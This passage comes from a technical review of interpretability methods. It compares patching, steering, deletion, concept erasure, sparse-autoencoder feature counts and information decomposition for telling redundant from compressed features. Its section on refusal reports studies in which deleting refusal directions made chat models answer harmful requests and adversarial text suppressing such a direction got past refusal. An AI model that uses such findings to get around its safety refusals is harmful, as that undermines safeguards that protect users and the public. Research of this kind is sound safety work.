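| Triangle, chance of answering "green" | Red | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

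When denoising has a large effect and noising a small one, the unit may have an active copy or a dormant backup. Suppression or a score near its maximum can also produce this pattern. Shared directions can too, as in the triangle code when the corrupted input has no colour. Neuron 1 cannot replace neuron 2 in that code because it does not distinguish green from blue, but restoring neuron 1 improves the network's prediction by ruling out red.

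When noising a unit has a large effect and denoising it has a small one, restoring the unit usually works only if something else is clean as well. The unit may be one step in a chain, or one of two copies that the next layer requires to agree. It may also share its neurons with another feature that determines the output when the patch is incomplete. In the triangle code, giving neuron 1 its value from a red input makes the network answer "red", even though neuron 2 still has its value for green.

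Similar effects in both directions mean that the unit's contribution roughly adds to the rest on those prompts. The unit could be the only source of the feature, one of several copies that the network averages, or part of a compressed or synergistic code. In the parity code, for example, neither neuron alone carries any information about the feature. But if the neurons are (1, 0) on the clean input and (0, 0) on the corrupted one, patching neuron 1 has an effect of 1 in both directions. The interaction is zero because neuron 2 has the same value on both inputs.

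A unit may show small effects in both directions only because it has the same activation on both prompts. Changing the corrupted prompt can then help to distinguish a copy from a shared unit. Neuron 1 of the triangle code is −1/2 for both green and blue, so patching it between those inputs does nothing, but patching it between green and red has a large effect. If a second head held a full copy of the triangle code, its output would differ for every pair of colours. Restoring that output alone could then recover the right colour each time, if the next layer can work from one copy. A claim of redundancy is therefore much stronger if two units, neither of which feeds the other, can each restore the whole margin across many different corruptions.

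## Steering and deleting directions

Steering and deletion act on a direction that the researcher chooses, whereas activation patching usually replaces a unit's whole output. The direction may span thousands of neurons and the outputs of many heads, so one intervention can reach copies of a feature that separate ablations would miss. However, the same direction may also carry parts of other features.

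### Adding and removing a direction

A steering vector v is usually the mean activation at one layer and token position for one set of prompts, such as formal requests, minus the mean for a contrasting set. Steering adds αv to the activation h, where α sets the strength.

Deletion uses the unit vector r that points the same way as v:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

Deleting a direction r removes however much of r each activation contains. Subtracting a fixed amount, h − αr, changes every activation equally and can overshoot on inputs that never had the feature. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, follow the common practice of deleting a direction at every layer but subtracting it at only one. Comparing the two methods therefore also compares changing every layer with changing a single layer.

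Zeroing a neuron is the special case of deleting a direction r in which r points along that neuron's axis. Ablating a head removes its entire output, whichever features that output contributes to. Deleting a direction from the residual stream removes what all earlier heads and neurons wrote along that direction and leaves the rest of their output in place.

In the copy code, the neurons hold (1, 1) when x is 1. Ablating neuron 1 leaves (0, 1), so the second copy survives. The difference of means is (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0), which removes both copies at once. Copies in other layers or at other token positions must be deleted separately.

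*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a large gap between the effects of ablating a unit and deleting a direction. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One first-layer unit separates function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction loss). Deleting the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

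Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature redundantly. The ratios do not give the size of the loss, and a random direction usually contains little of a layer's variance, so a direction with the same variance as the deleted one would be a fairer control. The gap could also arise without copies. If a thousand units each supply a thousandth of a signal, removing one unit does almost nothing, while deleting the direction removes the whole signal. Finding a small group of these units that can supply the feature without the others would be evidence for copies.

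### What each code predicts

In the copy code, the effect of steering depends on the readout. The table gives the output after adding 1 to one or both neurons when x is 0, and after setting one or both to 0 when x is 1.

| Readout | Steer one | Steer both | Delete one | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 if the average exceeds 3/4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

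If steering one copy is enough to produce the feature's effect, removing the feature requires deleting both copies, but if the unsteered copy overrides the steered one, deleting either is enough.

A weak response to steering does not by itself show that other copies of the information counteracted it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of its answers, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and improved on its first attempt while the steering continued. It recovered partly by reading its own text, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases.

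In a compressed code, steering along one feature's direction also changes the readouts of the others. If the feature directions have length 1, adding αw_i changes the readout along w_j by α(w_j·w_i), which is α times the cosine between the two directions. In the triangle code, that cosine is −1/2, so adding red at strength 1 lowers the green and blue readouts by 1/2 each. If green is present at strength 1, adding red at strength 2 cancels its readout.

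The effect of deletion depends on ρ², where ρ is the cosine between two directions. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, note that deleting one direction leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. The same fraction of its readout survives, so deleting red leaves green and blue at 3/4 strength. When the cosine is 0.1, steering by 1 along one direction moves the other feature by 0.1, but deleting that direction weakens the other feature by only 1%. Steering can therefore reveal small overlaps that are barely detectable by deletion.

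The parity code has no steering vector. Its neurons average (1/2, 1/2) whether the exclusive-or is 0 or 1, so the difference of means is zero.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure is meant to remove a concept from a layer while changing the layer as little as possible. An early method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats until no classifier succeeds. The number of rounds can exceed the number of copies of the concept. Training adjusts the classifier's direction to account for noise in the activations, so the first deletion can leave some of the signal behind even if the network has only one copy.

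LEACE, a method from 2023, replaces the repeated rounds with a formula:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated, P selects the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After this edit, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary deletion of a difference of means is the special case where the data already have zero mean and need no rescaling.

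*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space for a concept with two values. This is true however many copies the layer contains, so success with one direction does not show that there was only one copy. LEACE removes nothing if the concept has no linear relationship with the activations, so it would leave the parity code untouched, even though a nonlinear readout could recover the feature exactly. Methods that target nonlinear information must remove more of the space. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method preserved fewer dimensions.

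Samanta and colleagues measured how erasing one feature affects another when both are compressed. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them, with features A and B fixed in opposite directions. Deleting B's direction reduced detection of B to chance but raised the squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE raised it to 0.044, because it minimizes the change to the layer as a whole and does not protect any particular feature.

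A slanted projection can delete one feature and spare another, unless the two lie on the same line. A method called SPLINCE uses such a projection to preserve the layer's covariance with a chosen task. In the triangle code, deleting red while sparing green weakens blue. The three directions add up to zero, so blue becomes the exact opposite of green. Blue's readout drops to 1/2, compared with 3/4 after ordinary deletion.

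A feature's absence from the output doesn't show that the network has erased it, either. Samanta and colleagues also trained networks to remove B from their output while holding the compressed representation fixed. Detection of B from the output fell to chance, but restoring a single bias brought the average score back to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why different vectors can act alike

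Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in the activations. If later layers ignore a direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

To first order, v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect. Adding any multiple of v₀ also has the same effect, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors whenever the rank of J is below the number of dimensions. But J varies with the prompt, and a vector is equivalent in general only if the added part has no effect on any prompt. The theorem does not guarantee that such a direction exists in a given model.

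Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added random vectors perpendicular to it, and used classifiers to score the outputs on 100 new prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 they had set as the limit for a negligible effect.

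This is weak evidence that later layers ignored the added vectors. The perturbations had length 1, and a raw difference of means can be much longer, so the additions may have been relatively small. When Venkatesh and Kurapath matched the lengths and compared logits directly, the perpendicular vector changed the output 54–105% as much as steering had. They emphasise that swapping the steering vector for a random one changed the logits even more, but that swap also removes the effect of steering. A trait classifier can easily miss a large change in output that is unrelated to the trait.

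They also estimated the size of the ignored space from the activations, which varied much in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Low variance means the model rarely uses a direction on those prompts, but later layers could still respond strongly if someone pushed the activations along it.

Two vectors can act alike for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different check:

- **Ignored directions.** The vectors differ only by a part that later layers do not read. Adding that part alone, at full length, should leave the logits unchanged.
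- **Copies.** Each vector feeds a separate source of the same feature. Each should work after the researcher removes its overlap with the other, and if one source is enough, the feature should survive deletion of either but not both.
- **Correlated features.** Formal prompts may also be longer and more polite, so vectors from different datasets can share a component. Removing the shared component should remove the common effect, and prompts that vary the properties independently should separate them.

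### Directions that open a dormant path

A vector can also produce the right behaviour by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

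Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as if the researcher had patched the third unit.

Patching either of two perpendicular directions is enough, but this does not show that the network holds two copies of x. Deleting (1, 1, 0) changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (1/2, −1/2, 1), which brings the output to 0. Deleting the third unit also brings the output to 0. If the network held two spare copies, deleting one would have left the other intact.

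Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained a direction in the eighth MLP layer to carry the order of the two names. Patching that direction reduced the margin for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on later layers. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, patching the rest reduced the margin by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, reducing the margin by 127.5%, compared with 140.7% before.

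Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, patching (1, 1, 0) adds 4 to the output, patching the third unit adds 4, and patching the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0), subtracts 4. These effects sum to 4, the effect of patching the whole state.

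Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess in published results to training that keeps rewarding larger effects. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire final state. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using the whole-state patch as a reference. They note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of dormant paths, but the comparison with the whole state is useful under either view.

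### Several directions for refusal

Refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, is the most studied case of one behaviour having several directions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. Adding this direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and deleting it makes them answer harmful ones. Wollschläger and colleagues then used gradient search to find cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction has both effects.

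The directions in a cone of this kind are not spare copies, because deleting one spare would leave refusal intact. They could be copies that have to agree, or directions that disturb the same computation at different points. The three-unit network gives the same pattern with one working source. Perpendicular directions also depended on each other, since deleting one weakened the other in later layers.

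Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and deleting four produced more than deleting the difference of means. This is consistent with several directions making contributions to refusal that add up. The search favored directions with large effects, so it could have found dormant paths. But the model's inputs can affect at least one of the directions, because adversarial text trained to suppress it got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as deleting it did.

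Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of incomplete requests. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma-2-9B, steering along any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Deletion separated them sharply:

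| Share of refused harmful prompts that the model answered after deletion | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 directions | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A shared component can explain both results without copies. Suppose each direction is an equal mix of a common core and a part of its own, which gives pairwise cosines of 0.5. Steering along any of them pushes the core, and a stronger push makes up for the imperfect alignment. Deletion can't be strengthened in this way. Removing one direction leaves half of the core's readout, while removing the average of all 11, in which the separate parts largely cancel, leaves about 8%. Joad and colleagues found supporting evidence with sparse autoencoders, which identified a small set of features common to all 11 kinds and a longer list of specific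 ones. The figures for single directions need some caution, because the paper also reports that deleting a general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% reported for this direction in Gemma on the pooled prompts.

The specific parts affect the style of a refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), steering along one direction made a model cite a lack of knowledge, and steering along another made it cite safety. A score that records only whether the model refused would make the two directions look interchangeable.

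*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and that different methods of finding it often worked equally well. When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, deleting even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. In Qwen, deletion also made the text less coherent. Redundant copies could explain why the refusals persisted, but so could a nonlinear code or a poor choice of directions. The deletions covered only the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have recomputed the refusal from the instruction.

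### Testing one place and all places

These interventions are more informative in combination. A researcher who suspects that two heads write the same feature can find the feature's direction in each head's output, steer and delete it in one head and then in both, and record the effects on that feature and on unrelated features.

| Encoding | Steer one | Delete one | Delete both | Unrelated features |
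|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, either enough | Full effect | Feature survives | Feature lost | Little change |
| Copies, averaged | Partial effect | Partial loss | Feature lost | Little change |
| Copies that must agree | No effect | Feature lost | No further loss | Little change |
| Compressed, in one head only | Full effect in that head | Lost if it is that head | Feature lost | Change according to the cosines |
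| Compressed and copied, either enough | Full effect | Feature survives | Feature lost | Main harm when both are deleted |

The last row is easy to misread. If each head holds the whole triangle code, deleting red in one head also weakens green there, but the other head still supplies both at full strength. A test that deletes red in only one head would therefore detect neither the loss of red nor the damage to green.

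Successive layers of the residual stream do not count as separate places, because the stream carries the same signal forward. If the feature returns after being deleted at one layer, a later component wrote it again, either from a surviving copy or by computing it afresh. Steering should also be kept too weak to saturate the behaviour, since any large enough push can look fully effective.

The best evidence that side effects come from overlap is that they match the cosines across many features. A positive push should strengthen features with positive cosines and weaken those with negative ones, reversing the push should reverse both changes, and deletion should weaken all of them in proportion to ρ². The researcher has to measure these changes in later behaviour, because the readouts at the point of intervention follow the formula by arithmetic. Damage unrelated to the cosines suggests that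 later computation depends on the deleted feature. Even a close match shows only that the features overlap, which can happen in a space with more than enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

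## Measuring compression directly

To show that a layer compresses its features, researchers need to count the features that a decoder can recover from it and compare that count with the number of dimensions. Finding no copies of a feature is not enough, because the feature may have its own dimension. Side effects from steering show only that directions overlap.

### When sharing dimensions pays

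In 2022, Elhage and colleagues worked out when a network gains from superposition. Their toy models compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Storing an extra feature lowers the reconstruction error, but cross-talk raises it if the feature's direction overlaps with others. Without the ReLU, the benefit never outweighs the cross-talk, so the model stores at most one feature per dimension. With the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions can lower the overall error if the features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together.

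Take two equally important features and one neuron. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and then has a value drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The network has two main options:

- It can store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. The expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4.
- It can store both in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂. It then makes errors only when both are present, and the expected squared error is p²/3.

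At p = 0.05, sharing the neuron reduces the error from about 0.016 to about 0.0008. If both features are always present, sharing increases the error from 0.083 to 0.333. The two options have equal error at p = 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16.

At the break-even point, the better weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found a similarly sharp boundary when they trained models with different levels of sparsity and importance.

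They also defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features in opposite directions have 1/2 each. In the triangle code, each colour has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three add up to the two available dimensions. In models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the trained features clustered around values like these. Elhage and colleagues warn that such neat geometry may be partly specific to their toy models.

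Copies can change this measure, depending on how a researcher lists the features. If two more neurons repeat the triangle code, each colour still scores 2/3, so the overlap remains visible even though the layer now has four neurons for three features. But if the researcher lists two copies in the same direction as separate features, each scores 1/2. Two features in opposite directions also score 1/2 each, because the formula squares the overlap.

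### An entropy-based count

The formula for dimensionality requires the feature directions, which are usually unknown in a trained network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features with a sparse autoencoder instead. It reconstructs a layer's N activations from a longer list of numbers, called latents, and a penalty on their total activation keeps most of them at zero. The count then takes four steps:

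1. Add up each latent's activation over many inputs.
2. Divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share p_i.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.
4. Take F = e^H as the effective number of features, and divide by the number of neurons to get ψ = F/N.

If k latents have equal shares, F equals k. Latents with small shares add little to F. Bereska and colleagues interpret a ψ above 1 as superposition.

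Suppose an autoencoder finds the three colours of the triangle code, with total activations of 50, 30 and 20. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030, and F is e^1.030, or 2.80. With two neurons, ψ is 1.40. Other cases give different results:

| Case | Neurons | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.95 |
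| Equal shares, but two latents divide red between them | 2 | 3.78 | 1.89 |
| Two copies of the code, one latent per colour | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Two copies of the code, separate latents for each copy | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

In the second row, ψ is below 1 although three features still share two neurons. Encoding three features without interference requires three perpendicular directions, which two neurons cannot provide, however rare green and blue are. F is therefore better understood as a measure of how many latents are in use and how evenly they are used than as the minimum number of neurons for an encoding without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues describe it.

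The last two rows show why the count cannot separate compression from redundancy. With one latent per colour, the copies add neurons but no features, which hides the compression. With separate latents, the same network appears compressed because each copy counts as a new feature.

### Tests of the count

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated a reference value from each model's weights and estimated it from an autoencoder alone. The two values had a correlation of 0.94, which supports using the measure to rank similar networks but does not show that the absolute counts are right.

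They also measured networks trained with dropout to compute the parity of small groups of bits. The count fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%, and it fell most sharply in narrow networks. One might have expected it to rise, since dropout rewards spare copies and Marshall and Kirchner had linked dropout to polysemantic neurons. Bereska and colleagues suggest that copies took up room that other features could have used. This fits the trade-off between redundancy and compression, but accuracy fell too, so the networks may simply have learned less. Removing neurons one at a time and in groups could show whether the networks trained with dropout had more copies.

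Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, also gave mixed results. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the feature count rose by up to 100% in image classifiers with two classes and fell by up to 60% in those with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In an 18-layer image network, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in late ones.

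They propose that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while networks without it must discard some features. The pattern had exceptions. In some cases, moderate adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it. The count also doesn't distinguish whether extra latents represent new defensive features, copies of old features, or narrower versions of them.

The results for sorting and reversing sequences agree better with the toy models. Bereska and colleagues gave transformers for these tasks fewer and fewer dimensions. The feature count settled at about 10 for sorting and 12 for reversal, and performance declined when the number of dimensions fell below that count. ψ did not rise above 1. They suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often for superposition to help.

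The count was much higher for a language model. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another, and they describe the larger figure as 20 times the number of neurons. Either figure would mean heavy compression if the latents matched the model's features.

### How autoencoders distort the count

Latents often do not match features one to one, and the errors can push the count in either direction.

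In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks, but no latent for punctuation in general. Larger dictionaries (autoencoders with more latents) make splitting worse. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), many of the additional latents are only more selective versions of existing ones. Splitting raises F, as in the table.

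In feature absorption, a general latent stops responding in cases that a specific latent covers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. The penalty for representing a dog is 2 with two latents of unit length, but only √2, about 1.41, with a single unit-length latent for the sum.

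An autoencoder can also combine independent features. With four colours and four shapes, it might use 16 latents for combinations such as "red triangle" instead of eight for the separate properties. If all combinations are equally common, F doubles from 8 to 16, even though the network itself might still use eight neurons without compression.

Too few latents cause the opposite problem, where the count misses features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with a single latent for two correlated features learns a blend of them, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing one well.

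Bereska and colleagues tested how the feature count changes with dictionary size. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting, and with a very strong one the autoencoder suppressed features. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. They also suggest that latents that always activate together are probably fragments of one feature. But two real copies of a feature also always activate together, so merging such latents would correct the feature count while hiding the redundancy.

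A low reconstruction error does not show that the autoencoder has found the right features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) compressed 256 known features into 64 dimensions and trained 200 autoencoders on the result. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered all the features. Depending on the settings, a typical feature's best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, below the 0.95 threshold for recovery. The latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Doubling the training time in one setting barely helped.

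The entropy count could therefore be right only because of the size of the dictionary. Most of the autoencoders had 256 latents, so if they used all of them about equally, F would be close to 256, the true number of features, even though almost no latent matched one. Plascencia tested only a basic type of autoencoder, and up to eight features were present at a time on average, so newer designs or sparser data might give better results.

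Standard evaluations may not expose the problem. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several tests. Evidence of compression is therefore stronger if the researcher also identifies features independently and shows that a decoder recovers more of them than the layer has dimensions.

### Storing features and computing with them

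A network may store more features than it can use. Shi and colleagues compare two kinds of decoder. One searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, and it can succeed when the layer's width is roughly proportional to the number of features present at once. The other is a single linear map that works for every combination of features, and it needs a width nearly proportional to the square of that number. A researcher's decoder can therefore recover features that the network's next layer cannot easily read. Shi and colleagues also note that, for some families of true-or-false tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

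Two small handcrafted networks show that the reverse can also happen. Both take a first and last name and must recognise eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning.

The first network has six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes, and each athlete is assigned a different set of three neurons. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and 1 if the last name does, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. "Peyton Manning" turns on three neurons, which passes the threshold of 2.5. "Peyton Ruth" turns on only the two neurons that the two athletes share, so it falls below the threshold. This design needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

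The second network has two neurons, however many athletes there are. It gives each first name a different score and the matching last name the opposite score. For instance, Babe is +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton is +2 and Manning −2. One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores. A correct pair adds up to 0 and leaves both neurons off, while an incorrect pair such as "Peyton Ruth" (2 − 1 = 1) turns one on. This works as long as no name belongs to two athletes.

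Both networks recognise more athletes than they have neurons, but only the first encodes the athletes in superposition. The first network's pattern of activity identifies which athlete is present, so a later layer could look up Babe Ruth's sport. In the second network, the neurons hold (0, 0) for every athlete, so no decoder can tell the athletes apart. The number of facts a network gets right therefore does not measure how many features it represents. A six-neuron network trained on this task used a mixture of the two methods.

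Removing a neuron also affects the two networks differently. In the first, it leaves four athletes with only two active neurons each, so the network rejects all four. As in the triangle code, this damages several features at once, which one would expect from a compressed code. In the second, removing either neuron affects no athlete but makes the network accept some wrong pairs, so a test on athletes alone would make the neuron look unused.

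### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to look for separate computations in the network's weights. A commenter on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that even a network with superposition cannot have more independent circuits than weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of components that each read one direction in the input and write one direction in the output. A matrix can have more components than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. The matrix that writes the features splits into five components, one per feature.

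For each input, a second network estimates which components the model needs, and training keeps that number small. Bushnaq and colleagues then require the output to stay nearly the same as the whole model's when all the other components are absent, when any combination of them is present, and when some are only partly switched on.

Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded components at once could wrongly discard them. Removing only one changes the output, so the stricter requirement classifies both as needed.

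The requirement also discourages splitting one real component into many narrow versions, because switching several of them on together would make the output too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with sparse latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

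There are too many subsets to check them all, so an earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), sampled them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the subsets that do the most harm. Their decomposition held up fairly well after 20 steps of this search, when the KL divergence between its output and the original model's was 0.83. It failed badly after 320 steps, when the divergence was 40.

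They argue that requiring complete success would be too strict because of superposition. Circuits that share dimensions all add a little cross-talk, even when the model is not using them. These contributions normally largely cancel, but a search could remove the negative ones and keep the positive ones until the total disrupts the output. To limit this, they apply the same removals to many inputs at once. They do not settle how much robustness is enough.

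We can only infer how the method would treat redundant components. Suppose components A and B hold copies of a feature and the next layer takes the maximum. Any subset that contains A or B then works. The method only has to classify one of them as needed, and the pressure to keep the number of needed components small favours leaving the other out. The omitted copy would look idle, as it does in a greedy circuit search. Training also penalises frequent use of a component slightly more than in proportion, so it may favour choosing A on some inputs and B on others, which would make two interchangeable copies look specialised for different inputs.

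If the next layer averages the copies or depends on both, removing either changes the output, so both should count as needed. They could still be hard to recognise as copies. When one matrix writes both from the same input direction, a single component can represent the pair. When different matrices write them, the copies get separate components, but researchers may later group components that the model needs on the same inputs into one mechanism. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are always in use or perfectly correlated.

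Bushnaq and colleagues found two computations that partly overlap. In one attention layer, a component that responds to verbs such as "is" interacts with two others. One detects "it", and the other mainly detects "there" but also "here" and "it". Both interactions respond to phrases like "it is", the first more strongly. Removing the interactions separately and together on such phrases would show whether either can compensate for losing the other. A more general test would build copies of a computation into a small network, decompose the network from several random starting points, and check whether the copy identified as needed changes between runs.

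## What partial information decomposition can and cannot fix

The effects of removing, patching or steering a unit depend on how later layers read it, even in the copy code, where both neurons always equal x. Partial information decomposition (PID) avoids this problem because it measures the information that units carry about a feature, regardless of how the network uses that information. It gives the copy code 1 bit of redundancy under every readout. But for many other codes, the amount of redundancy depends on which of about 20 definitions a researcher chooses, and none of them detects compression.

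### Three equations, four unknowns

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts, called atoms. Here the sources are units and the target is a feature. Redundancy, R, is available from either source alone. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one of them. Synergy, S, is available only from both together.

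The atoms have to satisfy three equations:

I₁ = R + U₁

I₂ = R + U₂

I₁₂ = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I₁ and I₂ are the mutual information between each source and the target, and I₁₂ is the mutual information between the target and both sources together. Anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate all three, but three equations cannot determine the four unknowns R, S, U₁ and U₂. For example, adding 0.1 bits to both R and S and subtracting 0.1 bits from both U₁ and U₂ leaves all three equations true.

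Some combinations of atoms are the same in every solution. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives the co-information, C:

C = I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂ = R − S

A positive C means that redundancy exceeds synergy, but it does not show how large either is. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I₁₂ − I₂ = U₁ + S, which is the information lost when source 1 is unavailable.

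### The segment of possible answers

If no atom may be negative, the possible solutions form a line segment. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe each point on it by its overlap, δ, which is the smaller of redundancy and synergy:

R = max(C, 0) + δ

S = max(−C, 0) + δ

The overlap can be anything from 0 to min(I₁, I₂) − max(C, 0). With zero overlap, there can be redundancy or synergy but not both, and the unique atoms are as large as possible. Hi-Fi, a method for rating how much each input variable matters to a prediction, gives this answer. At the maximum overlap, which the minimum mutual information (MMI) measure gives, redundancy equals the smaller of I₁ and I₂, as if the stronger source contained everything in the weaker one.

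Three other well-known measures also lie on the segment. Each has its own idea of what it means for two sources to hold the same information:

- I_dep counts as redundant at least the information that the sources would have in common if the target were the only link between them.
- BROJA, named after the initials of its five inventors, gives a source unique information only if it is more useful than the other source for some decision about the target.
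- I_min, the original measure from Williams and Beer, takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources carry about each value of the target, and averages these minimums.

Van Santen and colleagues prove that the overlap under I_dep is never larger than under BROJA, and that BROJA's is never larger than I_min's.

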